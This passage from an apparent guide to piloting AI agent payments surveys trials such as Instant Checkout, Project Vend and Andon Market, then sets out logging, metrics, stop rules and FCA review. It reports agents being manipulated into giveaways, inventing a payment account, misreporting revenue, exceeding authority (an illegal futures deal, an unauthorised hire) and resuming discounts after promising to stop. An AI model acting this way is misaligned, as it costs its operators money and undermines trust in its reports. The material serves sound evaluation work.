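| Mastercard in New Zealand, February 2026 | Cinema tickets; hotel | Cardholder | 2 | Both completed | Demonstration |
| Santander and Mastercard, March 2026 | One T-shirt | Not disclosed; the agent had preset limits | 1 | Completed | Demonstration |
| DBS and Visa, early 2026 | Food and drink | Not disclosed; the issuer controlled the process | "A series" | Completed; no failure count | Demonstration |
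| ING, Worldline and Visa, July 2026 | A product that met the user's conditions | User, with a passkey | 1 | Completed | Demonstration |
| Visa, BILL and Billtrust, October 2026 | Approved invoices from participating suppliers | Buyer, before the agent paid | Not disclosed | No error or dispute figures | Continuing pilot |
| Kinexys and Hyundai Card, November 2026 | Currency trades between two subsidiaries | Nobody within the limits; a person for some exceptions | No real payments | One trade refused | Simulation |

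None of the companies running the live pilots has reported a failed payment, a customer dispute or a refusal, but some may have occurred. Companies usually announce a demonstration after it succeeds, and those running the continuing pilots have not published the counts that would reveal a problem. A company that wants to learn from the pilots should ask the participants for the number of attempts, declines, duplicate payments and disputes.

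Refusals happen outside the pilots. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* cited a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents that shop with a customer's card number. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup with customers' permission. The same agent could therefore succeed with one household member's card and fail with another's.

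An agent that types a card number into an ordinary checkout can look like a criminal's bot and be refused. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub told Daly that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server may be routine for an agent but suspicious to a fraud filter. Visa and Mastercard identify the agent to the other parties in advance. A pilot that uses only recognised agents and cooperating merchants will therefore avoid many of these refusals, and its success rate does not show how the agent would perform at merchants that have not joined.

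Stripe gets around JPMorgan's block by giving the agent a one-time virtual card, according to PYMNTS. Merchants complain that the card networks classify this card as commercial, which makes it more expensive to accept. A pilot that counts only completed payments would not measure this extra cost.

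## What did longer trials with real customers and real money show?

In trials that lasted a month or more, most of the reported problems were ones a spending limit can't prevent. OpenAI tightly restricted every payment in Instant Checkout, its feature for buying products inside ChatGPT, but shoppers bought little and merchants wanted to keep their own checkouts. In Project Vend, Anthropic had an AI agent run a small office shop, where it gave away stock and sold goods at a loss. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that experiment, later opened a larger shop in San Francisco, which was still losing money after five months.

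| Trial | Period | What the agent could do | Human control over purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant Checkout | September 2025 to March 2026 | Submit an order for one item from a participating US seller | The user confirmed every order |
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month in 2025 | Choose stock, set prices and give discounts | Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler |
| Project Vend, second phase | Several months in 2025 | The same, with better tools and more shops | A person checked each purchase |
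| Andon Market | Since April 2026 | Pay suppliers and contractors, set prices and manage staff | The founders supervised |

### Instant Checkout and its one-item limit

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes Instant Checkout, which began on 29 September 2025 and let users in the United States buy one item at a time from US sellers on the online marketplace Etsy. To buy a product ChatGPT suggested, the user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, delivery details and card. The merchant then charged a payment token limited to that purchase and shipped the goods. OpenAI planned to allow baskets of several items and expected more than a million Shopify merchants to join soon.

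These limits left little room for an expensive mistake, because the agent could buy only one item at a time, and only after the user confirmed it. OpenAI's announcements give no count of wrong orders, refunds or disputes, so they don't show how often the limits prevented a mistake.

The one-item limit also seems to have put customers off. Walmart joined in November with about 200,000 products, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, later told Wired that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was only a third as high for products sold inside ChatGPT as for those that sent shoppers to Walmart's website. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that Danker thought customers feared receiving five boxes when they wanted one, and didn't want to buy an item separately when they already had others in their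 Walmart cart.

The comparison was uncontrolled. The two groups of products were different, and shoppers who click through to a shop may already be closer to buying. But the one-item limit would be a problem in the grocery pilot. A household that needs 12 products would have to confirm 12 orders, and at two payments a day, that would take six days. A $50 limit on the whole basket would cap the loss and still let the household order everything at once.

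Far fewer merchants took part than the million OpenAI had expected. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Shopify's president said in early March 2026 that around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that Shopify had earlier given a figure closer to 30.

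AI companies, rather than merchants, may have limited how many merchants took part. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said in remarks quoted by TechRound that the companies running the AI applications controlled access, and that he expected thousands more merchants to join within weeks. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s retail push highlights AI’s data integration hurdle*, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes a retailer with about $300 million in annual sales that applied to join and learned that the rollout was moving slowly.

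### Why OpenAI changed course

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). On 24 March, OpenAI explained the removal in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), writing that the first version had not been flexible enough, that merchants could use their own checkouts, and that it would focus on helping people find products. It did not mention fraud, mistaken purchases or any other safety problem.

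The commercial reasons are well supported. Etsy told Modern Retail that it had not seen a large volume of sales. An executive at another large retailer had said in October that the feature would need live stock information, coupons, loyalty points and store pick-up before it was ready. Retailers have an interest in controlling the checkout, where they can show customers other products and collect data about them. But shoppers' behaviour also supports the commercial explanation. In a March 2026 survey, Forrester found that regular users of AI answer engines in the US, the UK and Canada used them less for completing a purchase than for any other purpose the survey covered.

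The technical problems matter more to a company planning a pilot, because an agent will place a bad order if the product data is wrong, even if it reads that data correctly. According to a CNBC report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies*, Instant Checkout did not always show current item information. Forrester describes shoppers seeing products that were out of stock, or that the merchant had never meant to sell through ChatGPT.

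Suppose the grocer raises the price of eggs from $4 to $5 at noon, but the agent's product list dates from the morning. An authorisation check that compares the charge with the old list will reject a legitimate order. The company can avoid this by fetching the current price and stock from the grocer just before payment, and checking with the user again if either has changed.

Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT”*, a blog post that relays The Information's reporting, adds sales tax, payment rules and fraud detection to the list of obstacles. Fraud detection comes closest to a safety reason, but the post presents it as something OpenAI found hard to build and reports no losses from fraud. The end of Instant Checkout is therefore poor evidence that agent payments are dangerous, but so few people completed a purchase that it is equally poor evidence that the payments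 are safe.

Merchants had to supply accurate stock and price information as well as connect payments. At launch, OpenAI told merchants already using Stripe that they could accept agent payments with as little as one line of code, but that covered only the payment connection. Stripe powered the checkout, so it gains if more merchants join. A company planning a pilot should ask merchants who have already joined how long it took.

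### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

After March, OpenAI directed merchants towards apps that run inside ChatGPT. Walmart's app lets customers link their Walmart accounts, use loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart. According to Forrester, most merchants with apps still send customers to their own websites to pay. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that Gap was an exception and continued to pursue checkout in the chat.

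OpenAI returned to payments in November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet works through agents that OpenAI calls dots, which never have access to the user's card number. An agent finds a product, and the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before approving the payment with a face or fingerprint scan (Khaama Press, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping*, 2026).

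Since Instant Checkout, OpenAI has loosened the limits on merchants but tightened those on users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says businesses can accept the wallet with their existing systems, provided their websites and fraud filters don't block the agent, so it can reach merchants that never built a connection to ChatGPT. Free users could try Instant Checkout, but the wallet started with a much smaller group, adult US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. This trade-off seems sensible, because an agent that visits unfamiliar websites will fail in more ways, and a small group of users limits how many people each failure affects.

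The commercial aim has not changed. In Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on payment products, describes the wallet as the next step after product discovery. OpenAI eventually plans to let users delegate purchases within set spending limits, product categories and periods. Instant Checkout provides almost no evidence about how such delegation would work in practice, because its users confirmed every purchase.

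### Project Vend's first month

Anthropic's agent made many more decisions. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

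The agent could search the real web for products but could not do business with real suppliers. Its email tool could not send messages to the outside world. Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and Andon staff restocked the shelves.

These restrictions proved useful on 31 March 2025, when the agent hallucinated a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know exactly what caused this. If the agent had been given a working email account and a company card, it could have involved real suppliers in the confusion.

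The shop lost money. Anthropic shows the decline in a chart but gives no total. The steepest drop came after the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes, a running joke among the staff, and priced them below cost. It also let customers talk it into discount codes and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

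A spending cap could have limited the size of the cube order, but it would not have stopped the discounts. Suppose the shop buys a snack for $3.20 and sells it for $4. With a 25% discount, the customer pays $3 and the shop loses 20 cents on every sale. The agent offered a discount of that size to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. An agent that sets prices needs a fixed rule outside the model that blocks sales below cost.

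Incoming payments also need a rule. For a time, the agent told customers to send money to a Venmo account that it had made up. Spending limits don't prevent this. The simplest fix is to have ordinary software supply the account details, so that the model never writes them.

One weakness became visible only because the trial continued. After an employee questioned the staff discount, the agent agreed and said it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A company running a one-day test would probably have recorded the announcement as a successful correction.

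### Project Vend's second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer second phase, in which the company replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also added machines, so the agent ran two in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. The agent could now use a web browser, keep customer records and see what the shop had paid for each item. It could also create payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering a special item. It still could not pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase.

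The shop did better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, although Anthropic again gives no profit total in the text. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting a customer. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic.

A second agent, which acted as the shop's manager, was much less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and both cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. It denied more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have improved in spite of the manager.

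The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a good argument against replacing a human approval step with a second copy of a payment agent. The manager's reports were also not entirely reliable. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the difference between the first two figures is $12,350.80. A pilot's totals should come from payment records, not from the agent's own summary.

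Anthropic can't say how much each change helped, because it upgraded the model, tools and instructions during the same period, with no clear boundary between the phases. Employees had also begun to lose interest in demanding discounts after months of trying to trick the agent, so part of the improvement may have come from customers being less demanding.

The agents remained easy to mislead. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the manager agent drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the employee if the market price rose and collect if it fell. At 80 cents a pound, it would have owed $60. The contract would also have been illegal, because a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee pointed this out.

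The purchase check might never have caught the onion contract, because the agents would have agreed to it in conversation and owed money later, if at all. Similarly, the shopkeeper agent offered an employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, before someone told it that it had no authority to hire.

Anthropic's employees may also have been gentler on the agent than strangers would be. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A pilot that recruits only friendly users could easily miss this weakness, so pilots should let a few participants try to cheat the agent, perhaps for a small reward.

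### Andon Market

Andon Labs' next agent, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a debit card, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna's shop, Andon Market, opened on a San Francisco shopping street on 10 April 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on New York Times reporting. Luna found contractors to prepare the premises, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two shop assistants.

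This trial was far broader than a domain-limited pilot. The reports mention a budget but no list of approved vendors or products, and the agent's purchases were correspondingly odd. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop full of candles, with no price tags. The agent also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then offered them for sale.

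A quantity limit could have stopped that order, but only if the software counted individual items. If the covers came in packs of 250, the order would have been for four packs and would have passed a limit of 30. Project Vend's instructions had told the agent not to order much more than about 30 of any product, but this was only advice to the model.

The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of a Bloomberg report relayed by bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. The agent calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone was $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day. The founders had signed the three-year lease themselves, and its total rent of $270,000 was nearly three times the agent's $100,000 budget, so the budget did not cap what the experiment could cost Andon Labs.

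Andon Labs did keep people in charge of some matters that could have hurt its employees. It legally employs the shop's staff, and people handle the pay when the agent cancels a shift. Errors in the agent's staffing schedule still closed the shop for several days, and it lost sales without any bad payment appearing in the records.

Other problems took months to emerge. In August, the agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the policy it had written and someone had to remind it. A spending cap that existed only in an agent's notes could fail in the same way after working for weeks, without any attack or change to the software.

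The shop was still losing money in September, when a visiting reporter found no customers there. It is hard to know how much of the loss was the agent's fault, because many new shops lose money at first and Andon Labs did not open a second shop with the same rent and budget under a human manager. The 1,000 toilet-seat covers and the closed days are better evidence about the agent, because they don't depend on local demand for another gift shop.

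### Repeating a trial under the same conditions

None of these shops ran twice from the same starting point, so it's impossible to tell from their results how much was the agent's ability and how much was luck. A simulation can separate the two, because developers can restart it with the same model, cash and instructions and compare the outcomes. Andon Labs built one called Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. Project Vend was the follow-up in the physical world.

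Average profit can be misleading if most runs go well and a few collapse. Suppose an agent makes $1,000 in four runs out of five and loses its entire $500 balance in the fifth. Its average profit is $700, but no run ends near that figure. A company that ran a single live pilot would have an 80% chance of seeing the $1,000 profit and no sign of the collapse. It should therefore check the worst simulated runs first and set the pilot's limits in case the live run goes as badly.

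A simulation includes only the situations its designers thought of, and Anthropic cites this kind of limitation as part of its reason for opening a real shop. Designers would probably have included late deliveries and customers who haggle, but few would have thought of an employee with a plan to trade onion futures.

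## What is recorded during a pilot, and who reviews it?

A live pilot can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate, but only if the company keeps enough information to notice them. It must record every payment the agent tries to make, from the user's instruction to any refund, including attempts that the authorisation check or the issuer refused. Software can compare most of these records with the limits. People still have to review a sample, because the agent can stay within the limits and still buy groceries the household didn't want.

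### The record of one payment

Suppose a household in the grocery pilot asks for its usual weekly shop and mentions that it has run out of oat milk. The agent orders almond milk. The completed record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Who supplies it | Entry (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions in use | The company | Version numbers of the model, instructions and spending rules |
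| User's instruction | The company | Tuesday 08:55: "Usual weekly shop, under $50. We're out of oat milk." |
| Agent's proposal | The company | 11 products from the grocer for $38, including two cartons of almond milk at $4 each |
| Authorisation check | The company | Allowed: approved grocer, under $50, first payment of the day, month's total rises from $80 to $118 |
| Issuer's decision | The card provider | Tuesday 09:00: approved for $38 |
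| Settled amount | The card provider | $35, because the grocer had run out of spinach priced at $3 |
| Delivered goods | The grocer | Wednesday 17:00: ten products, including the almond milk |
| Complaint | The household | Wednesday 18:00: wrong milk |
| Refund | The grocer | Friday: $8 |
| Finding | The reviewer | Permitted but wrong: the agent chose the wrong product |

The company needs all these entries to work out where the error happened. Here the agent made the mistake, because the almond milk was already in its proposal. If the proposal had listed oat milk and the grocer had delivered almond, the grocer would have made the substitution, and changing the agent would not help. A company that kept only the payment data would see an approved payee and an ordinary amount, and would miss the error.

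Several entries in the record come from other companies, sometimes days later, so every company has to use the same order number. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant sends a signed message when it creates an order and another when the order changes. OpenAI tells merchants to use the order-change message to report changes to a refund or chargeback. Without such messages, the people running a pilot have to collect refund records by hand.

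The version numbers help explain a sudden rise in errors. If the wrong-milk orders begin on the day the company rewrites the agent's instructions, the new instructions are a likely cause. Some UK financial firms did not adapt their monitoring as their AI systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing these decisions down before launch in a file that software can read. A Policy Card lists what an agent may do, which events the company logs, how long it keeps the logs and how often it reviews them. A program then checks the card for gaps and rejects it if the company would delete records before the next review. This is a weak check for payments, because a company that reviews its records every 30 days and deletes them after 30 would pass, yet a customer may dispute a card payment months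 after the purchase.

### Measures and their denominators

Suppose the agent proposes 2,130 orders in a month. The software sends 213 unusual ones to customers for approval, and the customers reject 30. The agent submits the other 2,100 for payment. The authorisation check and the issuer refuse 100 of them, of which 30 broke a limit and 70 should have gone through. The remaining 2,000 payments complete.

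| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpermitted payments | Completed payments that broke a limit | All completed payments | 0 of 2,000 |
| Unpermitted attempts | Payment requests that broke a limit | All payment requests | 30 of 2,100 (1.4%) |
| Permitted but wrong payments, except duplicates | Sampled payments inside the limits that the user did not want or owe | All payments in the random sample | 6 of 200 (3%) |
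| Duplicates | Completed payments for an order already paid | All completed payments | 4 of 2,000 (0.2%) |
| Legitimate payments refused | Refused requests that should have gone through | Those requests plus all completed payments | 70 of 2,070 (3.4%) |
| Approvals requested | Orders sent to a person | All orders proposed | 213 of 2,130 (10%) |
| Time to detection | Total hours from each wrong payment to its discovery | Number of wrong payments found | 900 hours for 30 payments (average 30 hours) |
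| Money recovered | Refunds for wrong payments | Money lost on the wrong payments found | $450 of $600 (75%) |

Of the 30 wrong payments, four were duplicates, 22 were for orders that customers complained about, and four were for orders that only the reviewers found to be wrong. Customers had complained about only two of the six wrong orders in the random sample. If the sample is typical, about 60 of the month's 2,000 payments were wrong in ways other than duplication, more than twice the 26 the company knows about. A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate, but counting complaints alone would have given a much lower one.

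Time to detection and money recovered are easy to misread because they cover only the errors that somebody found. Reviewers often find errors that went unnoticed for weeks, so the average time to detection can rise when a company starts reviewing more carefully. The company should also report the longest time to detection, since an average can obscure one error that went undetected for months.

A company can make its agent look safer by having it refuse more payments, including legitimate ones. Manifund's *Benchmarking for AI safety when spending human money*, a funding proposal by Conor Plunkett, describes a planned benchmark, PayBench, that would always report two rates together. The unsafe action rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent goes ahead when it should have stopped or asked. The false refusal rate is the share in which it stops, or asks unnecessarily, when it should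 have gone ahead.

PayBench would test whether an agent buys when it should and stops when it should, using matched pairs of scenarios that differ in one detail. In the grocery pilot, a $47 basket with $2 delivery costs $49, and the agent should buy it. With $4 delivery, the same basket costs $51, and the agent should stop or ask. An agent that refuses everything handles the second basket correctly but fails on the first. Plunkett, who works on agent payments at the infrastructure company Crossmint, would also separate small, recoverable mistakes from expensive or irreversible ones. The proposal has no results yet, but any company can copy the method cheaply.

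The company also has to define a breach before the pilot starts. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) gives the example of a user who sets a maximum of £200 and an agent that finds the product for £202. That payment is unpermitted even if the user is happy with it, so a check that blocks it has not refused a legitimate payment. Without this rule, staff could relabel breaches as good service. If many customers want to spend slightly more, the company can raise the limit and record the change.

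### Denied attempts and near misses

A near miss is an error that a person or a control caught before it cost anything. Examples include an attempted payment to an electronics shop that the allowlist blocks, an order for forty lemons that the household rejects on the confirmation screen, and a repeated order that the grocer's software detects.

Near misses can reveal a change that completed payments don't show. Suppose the example pilot has no unpermitted payments in its first two months, but unpermitted attempts rise from 30 to 300 after a model update. The agent now breaks its limits about ten times as often, and only the check prevents losses. If the agent finds a way to pay that avoids the check, such as a browser with a saved card, those attempts could become payments.

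Reviewers also need the denied attempts to find payments that were refused by mistake. In the example month, 70 of the 100 refusals were mistakes, perhaps because the company's price list was out of date or the issuer's fraud filter flagged the agent as suspicious. Those households didn't get their groceries, and a log of completed payments would not include their orders.

UK financial firms already have to tell the FCA about major incidents, and according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the same rules will cover significant AI failures and near misses. A refused $51 basket is unlikely to count as significant, but hundreds of agents trying to pay the same unknown recipient might. A company that keeps no record of denied attempts could not report such an incident.

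### From scripted tests to sampled review

A cautious company observes the agent in four stages: scripted tests without money, shadow running, payments that require approval, and unattended payments of which a sample is reviewed.

In a scripted test, engineers prepare a situation and know the right result in advance. OpenAI's launch tests for merchants are a concrete case. Merchants run them in a test environment and document each one with logs of the requests and responses. Besides handling declined cards and repeated requests, the merchant has to show that:

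- shipping options and tax appear once the buyer gives a valid address;
- the total changes when the buyer chooses another shipping option;
- a missing field or an out-of-stock product produces the right error;
- a request that reuses an earlier request's identifier with different contents produces a conflict.

The last test would matter in the grocery pilot. If the agent orders four lemons, loses the confirmation, and retries with an order for forty, the shop should reject the retry instead of changing the original order or creating another.

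These tests examine the merchant's system, not the agent's judgement. A merchant could pass all of them and still receive an order for almond milk from an agent that should have bought oat. The company running the pilot therefore needs its own scripts for the agent and should run each several times, because the same request can produce different purchases. PayBench plans to run each scenario five times and to test a simple program that always buys the cheapest option and never asks for approval. If an AI agent does no better than that program, the company has little reason to accept the extra risk.

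Some scripts have no obvious right answer. For example, if the household's usual milk is sold out, the agent could buy another brand or buy none. For cases that depend on unstated preferences, Plunkett would ask ten people what they would want and keep the scenario only if at least seven agreed.

Shadow running replaces the scripts with real requests. The agent prepares an order but has no payment credential, so it can't buy anything. The household shops as usual without seeing the agent's order, and the company then compares that order with what the household bought. Suppose the agent proposes 11 products and the household buys 12, with nine in common. Software can list the differences, but the household has to say which ones matter. A different brand of bread may be fine, while a product containing nuts could be dangerous.

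The authorisation check also runs during this stage, using a simulated monthly total. The company can then see how often its limits would refuse ordinary orders, such as a household's fourth $45 shop of the month, before anyone relies on the agent for food.

A large difference between the error rates in scripted tests and in shadow running suggests that the scripts miss something about real households. PayBench includes a similar comparison, in which Plunkett would rerun 25 of its simulated scenarios in a more realistic test environment. Shadow running can't show whether the issuer will approve the payment, what the grocer will deliver or how refunds work.

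Payments with an approval step fill those gaps, because the company now uses real money and a person confirms each order. The company should record whether the person confirmed, changed or rejected the order, and how long they looked at it. A confirmation after two seconds is poor evidence that all 11 products were right. If the company employs trained reviewers, it can measure their attention by mixing in orders with known errors, while making sure none of these orders reaches the grocer.

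Once the agent pays unattended, reviewers examine a random sample of payments along with every complaint, duplicate and refusal. They should calculate error rates from the random sample alone, since they see the other cases only because something seemed wrong. The reviewers should not belong to the team that built the agent. They should compare the instruction with the delivery before they read the agent's explanation, which may make a bad choice sound reasonable. An AI model can help sort the records but should not make the final judgement, since one AI judge in APort Vault missed more than a third of the confirmed payments.

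### Stop rules

A stop rule sets a threshold at which somebody must pause or restrict the pilot. Each Policy Card must contain at least one critical threshold that triggers an audit or escalation, but an audit doesn't stop the next payment. A payment pilot must also specify what action to take, who is responsible for it and how quickly they must act.

| Threshold in the grocery pilot | Who acts | Time allowed | Action |
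| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One completed payment to anyone but the grocer | Software | Immediate | Freeze all 500 agents' cards |
| Three duplicate payments within an hour | Engineer on duty | 15 minutes | Block new payments |
| 20 unpermitted attempts in a day | Engineer on duty | Four hours | Return to the previous version of the agent |
| Five wrong orders among the 50 reviewed in a week | Head of the pilot | One working day | Restore the approval step for every order |

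The thresholds are invented but based on the example month. The agent normally makes about one unpermitted attempt a day, so 20 would be a clear change. At an error rate of 3%, a weekly sample of 50 contains one or two wrong orders on average. A threshold of two would stop the pilot so often that staff might start to ignore the threshold.

The longer the engineer is allowed to take, the larger the loss can be. Suppose a fault produces 20 unwanted $50 orders an hour and somebody notices after three hours. If the engineer stops the agents 15 minutes later, the gross loss is 3.25 × $1,000 = $3,250. If the engineer takes four hours, it is $7,000. But if a fault makes all 500 agents order at once, they could spend $25,000 before anyone reads an alert. Only software can act that quickly, so the pilot also needs its $10,000 daily cap.

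The company should rehearse the stop in its test environment and measure how long the agents can still make payments after the alert. Freezing the cards blocks new charges, but someone also has to ask the grocer to cancel orders it has already accepted. The engineer on duty needs the authority to stop the pilot without asking a manager, especially at night.

National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some UK firms had deployed AI tools before establishing clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions.

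### Outside review by the Financial Conduct Authority

The FCA runs two AI programmes that include work on agent payments. One is a test environment for early experiments, and the other accompanies live pilots.

| | Supercharged Sandbox | AI Live Testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | Secure cloud with synthetic and curated data | Live markets with real customers |
| Stage of the product | Early development and experiments | A mature prototype, within months of launch |
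| Second cohort | 21 organisations, July to December 2026 | Eight firms, from April to the end of 2026 |
| Agent payments | One of the cohort's areas of work | One of the cohort's uses of AI |

Applicants to the Supercharged Sandbox need an innovative use of AI in finance, a realistic test plan and a clear need for the facilities. According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page, 199 organisations applied for the second cohort. TrueLayer, which provides payments directly from customers' bank accounts, was one of those selected. Russell (2026), in *TrueLayer selected for FCA's Supercharged Sandbox to test agentic payments*, says the company will test how agents can start and complete these payments securely for consumers.

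This programme can improve a design before a live pilot, but it can't show how customers will respond. NayaOne's *Inside the FCA’s Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* reports that several teams in an earlier cohort narrowed their products or made their agents less risky after sustained testing. NayaOne supplies the platform, so it has an interest in such results. The teams did not connect to live systems, and the FCA does not treat participation as product approval.

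AI Live Testing has stricter entry conditions. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, an applicant must have identified its system's risks and done some testing, and must be able to show how it would test the system against those risks in live use. It must also hold any permissions it needs for regulated activities. A company with only an idea for a grocery agent would not qualify, but it might after completing shadow running.

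Each test has three phases:

1. In discovery, the firm, the FCA and its technical partner Advai discuss the system's purpose, design, oversight and main risks.
2. In framework validation, they examine the firm's tests, safeguards and monitoring, and judge how well these address the risks.
3. In testing and evaluation, the firm runs the system in the live market and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The firm and the outside reviewers then assess the findings together.

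The firm does the testing and monitoring itself, and the FCA may ask to see the monitoring data. The outside review therefore depends heavily on the firm's records. If the grocery company never logged denied attempts, Advai could point out the gap but not recover the missing data. The FCA excludes auditing and technical certification from the programme, so a firm that completes it has not passed a safety inspection.

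The FCA can suspend or end a firm's participation at any time. Participation covers one use of AI, and the firm has to discuss any material change with the FCA. If the grocery company decided halfway through the test to let its agent shop at any supermarket, it would probably have to discuss this with the FCA first, because the agreed risks and measures might no longer fit the new use.

The second cohort includes Barclays, UBS and GoCardless, which collects payments from bank accounts. The FCA (2026) lists agentic payments among the cohort's uses of AI but does not say which firm is testing them. It plans to publish an evaluation of the programme in the first quarter of 2027.

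The FCA published its first examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. They include 20 short case studies and draw partly on both programmes, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The findings cover AI across financial services. Some firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation and made their systems harder to audit. A comparable failure in a payment pilot would be finding out, after an order is disputed, that nobody kept the user's instruction.

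In November, the FCA also opened the AI Spotlight Observatory, a public catalogue of AI uses, including agentic payments, from more than 200 organisations. Firms apply to be listed. A company planning a pilot could use it to find others working on similar products and ask for their counts of refused payments, duplicates and refunds.

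## How much does a pilot without failures prove?

If the grocery pilot completes 6,000 payments in three months and none breaks a limit, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 payment in 2,000 would break one. This assumes that each payment is an independent test of the agent. If failures cluster by household, the company can conclude only that fewer than about 1 household in 170 would have a failure. Both conclusions apply only to the grocer, amounts, users and model version in the pilot.

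"Failure" here means an unpermitted payment, so it doesn't include payments that were permitted but wrong. Reviewers found six of those in a sample of 200 from the example pilot, and their true rate could be nearly 6%.

### The upper bound after a clean run

Suppose each payment has the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance that *n* payments all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 payments on average has a 90% chance of completing 100 payments without a failure, but only a 5% chance of completing 3,000.

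To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value is the 95% upper bound. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for medical pilots, which often treat so few patients that even fairly common side effects may not appear. When *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. For 6,000 payments without a failure, the bound is about 3/6,000, or 0.05%.

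| Failure rate to rule out | Clean payments needed | Time at 2,000 payments a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Under five days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Six to seven weeks |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 | Three months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15 months |

A company whose pilot has one failure can still support the same claim, but it needs more payments. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 payments with one failure, compared with about 3,000 with none.

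The formula also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study that reports no harm looked for it, and how many patients it followed for how long. If the grocery company's reviewers had checked only 600 of the 6,000 payments and found no unwanted orders, the bound on unwanted orders would be 0.5%, not 0.05%, because the other 5,400 payments would provide no evidence.

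### Payments from the same household

Each of the 500 households makes about 12 payments in three months, often for the same products and with similar instructions. If the agent handles a household's first order correctly, it will probably handle the second correctly too, so the second order is a weaker test than an order from a new household.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the values that language models express, gives a standard correction from survey research. The company divides the number of payments by 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of payments per household and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Every payment counts in full if ρ is 0, but each household counts as only one observation if ρ is 1, because the agent then either always fails for a household or never does.

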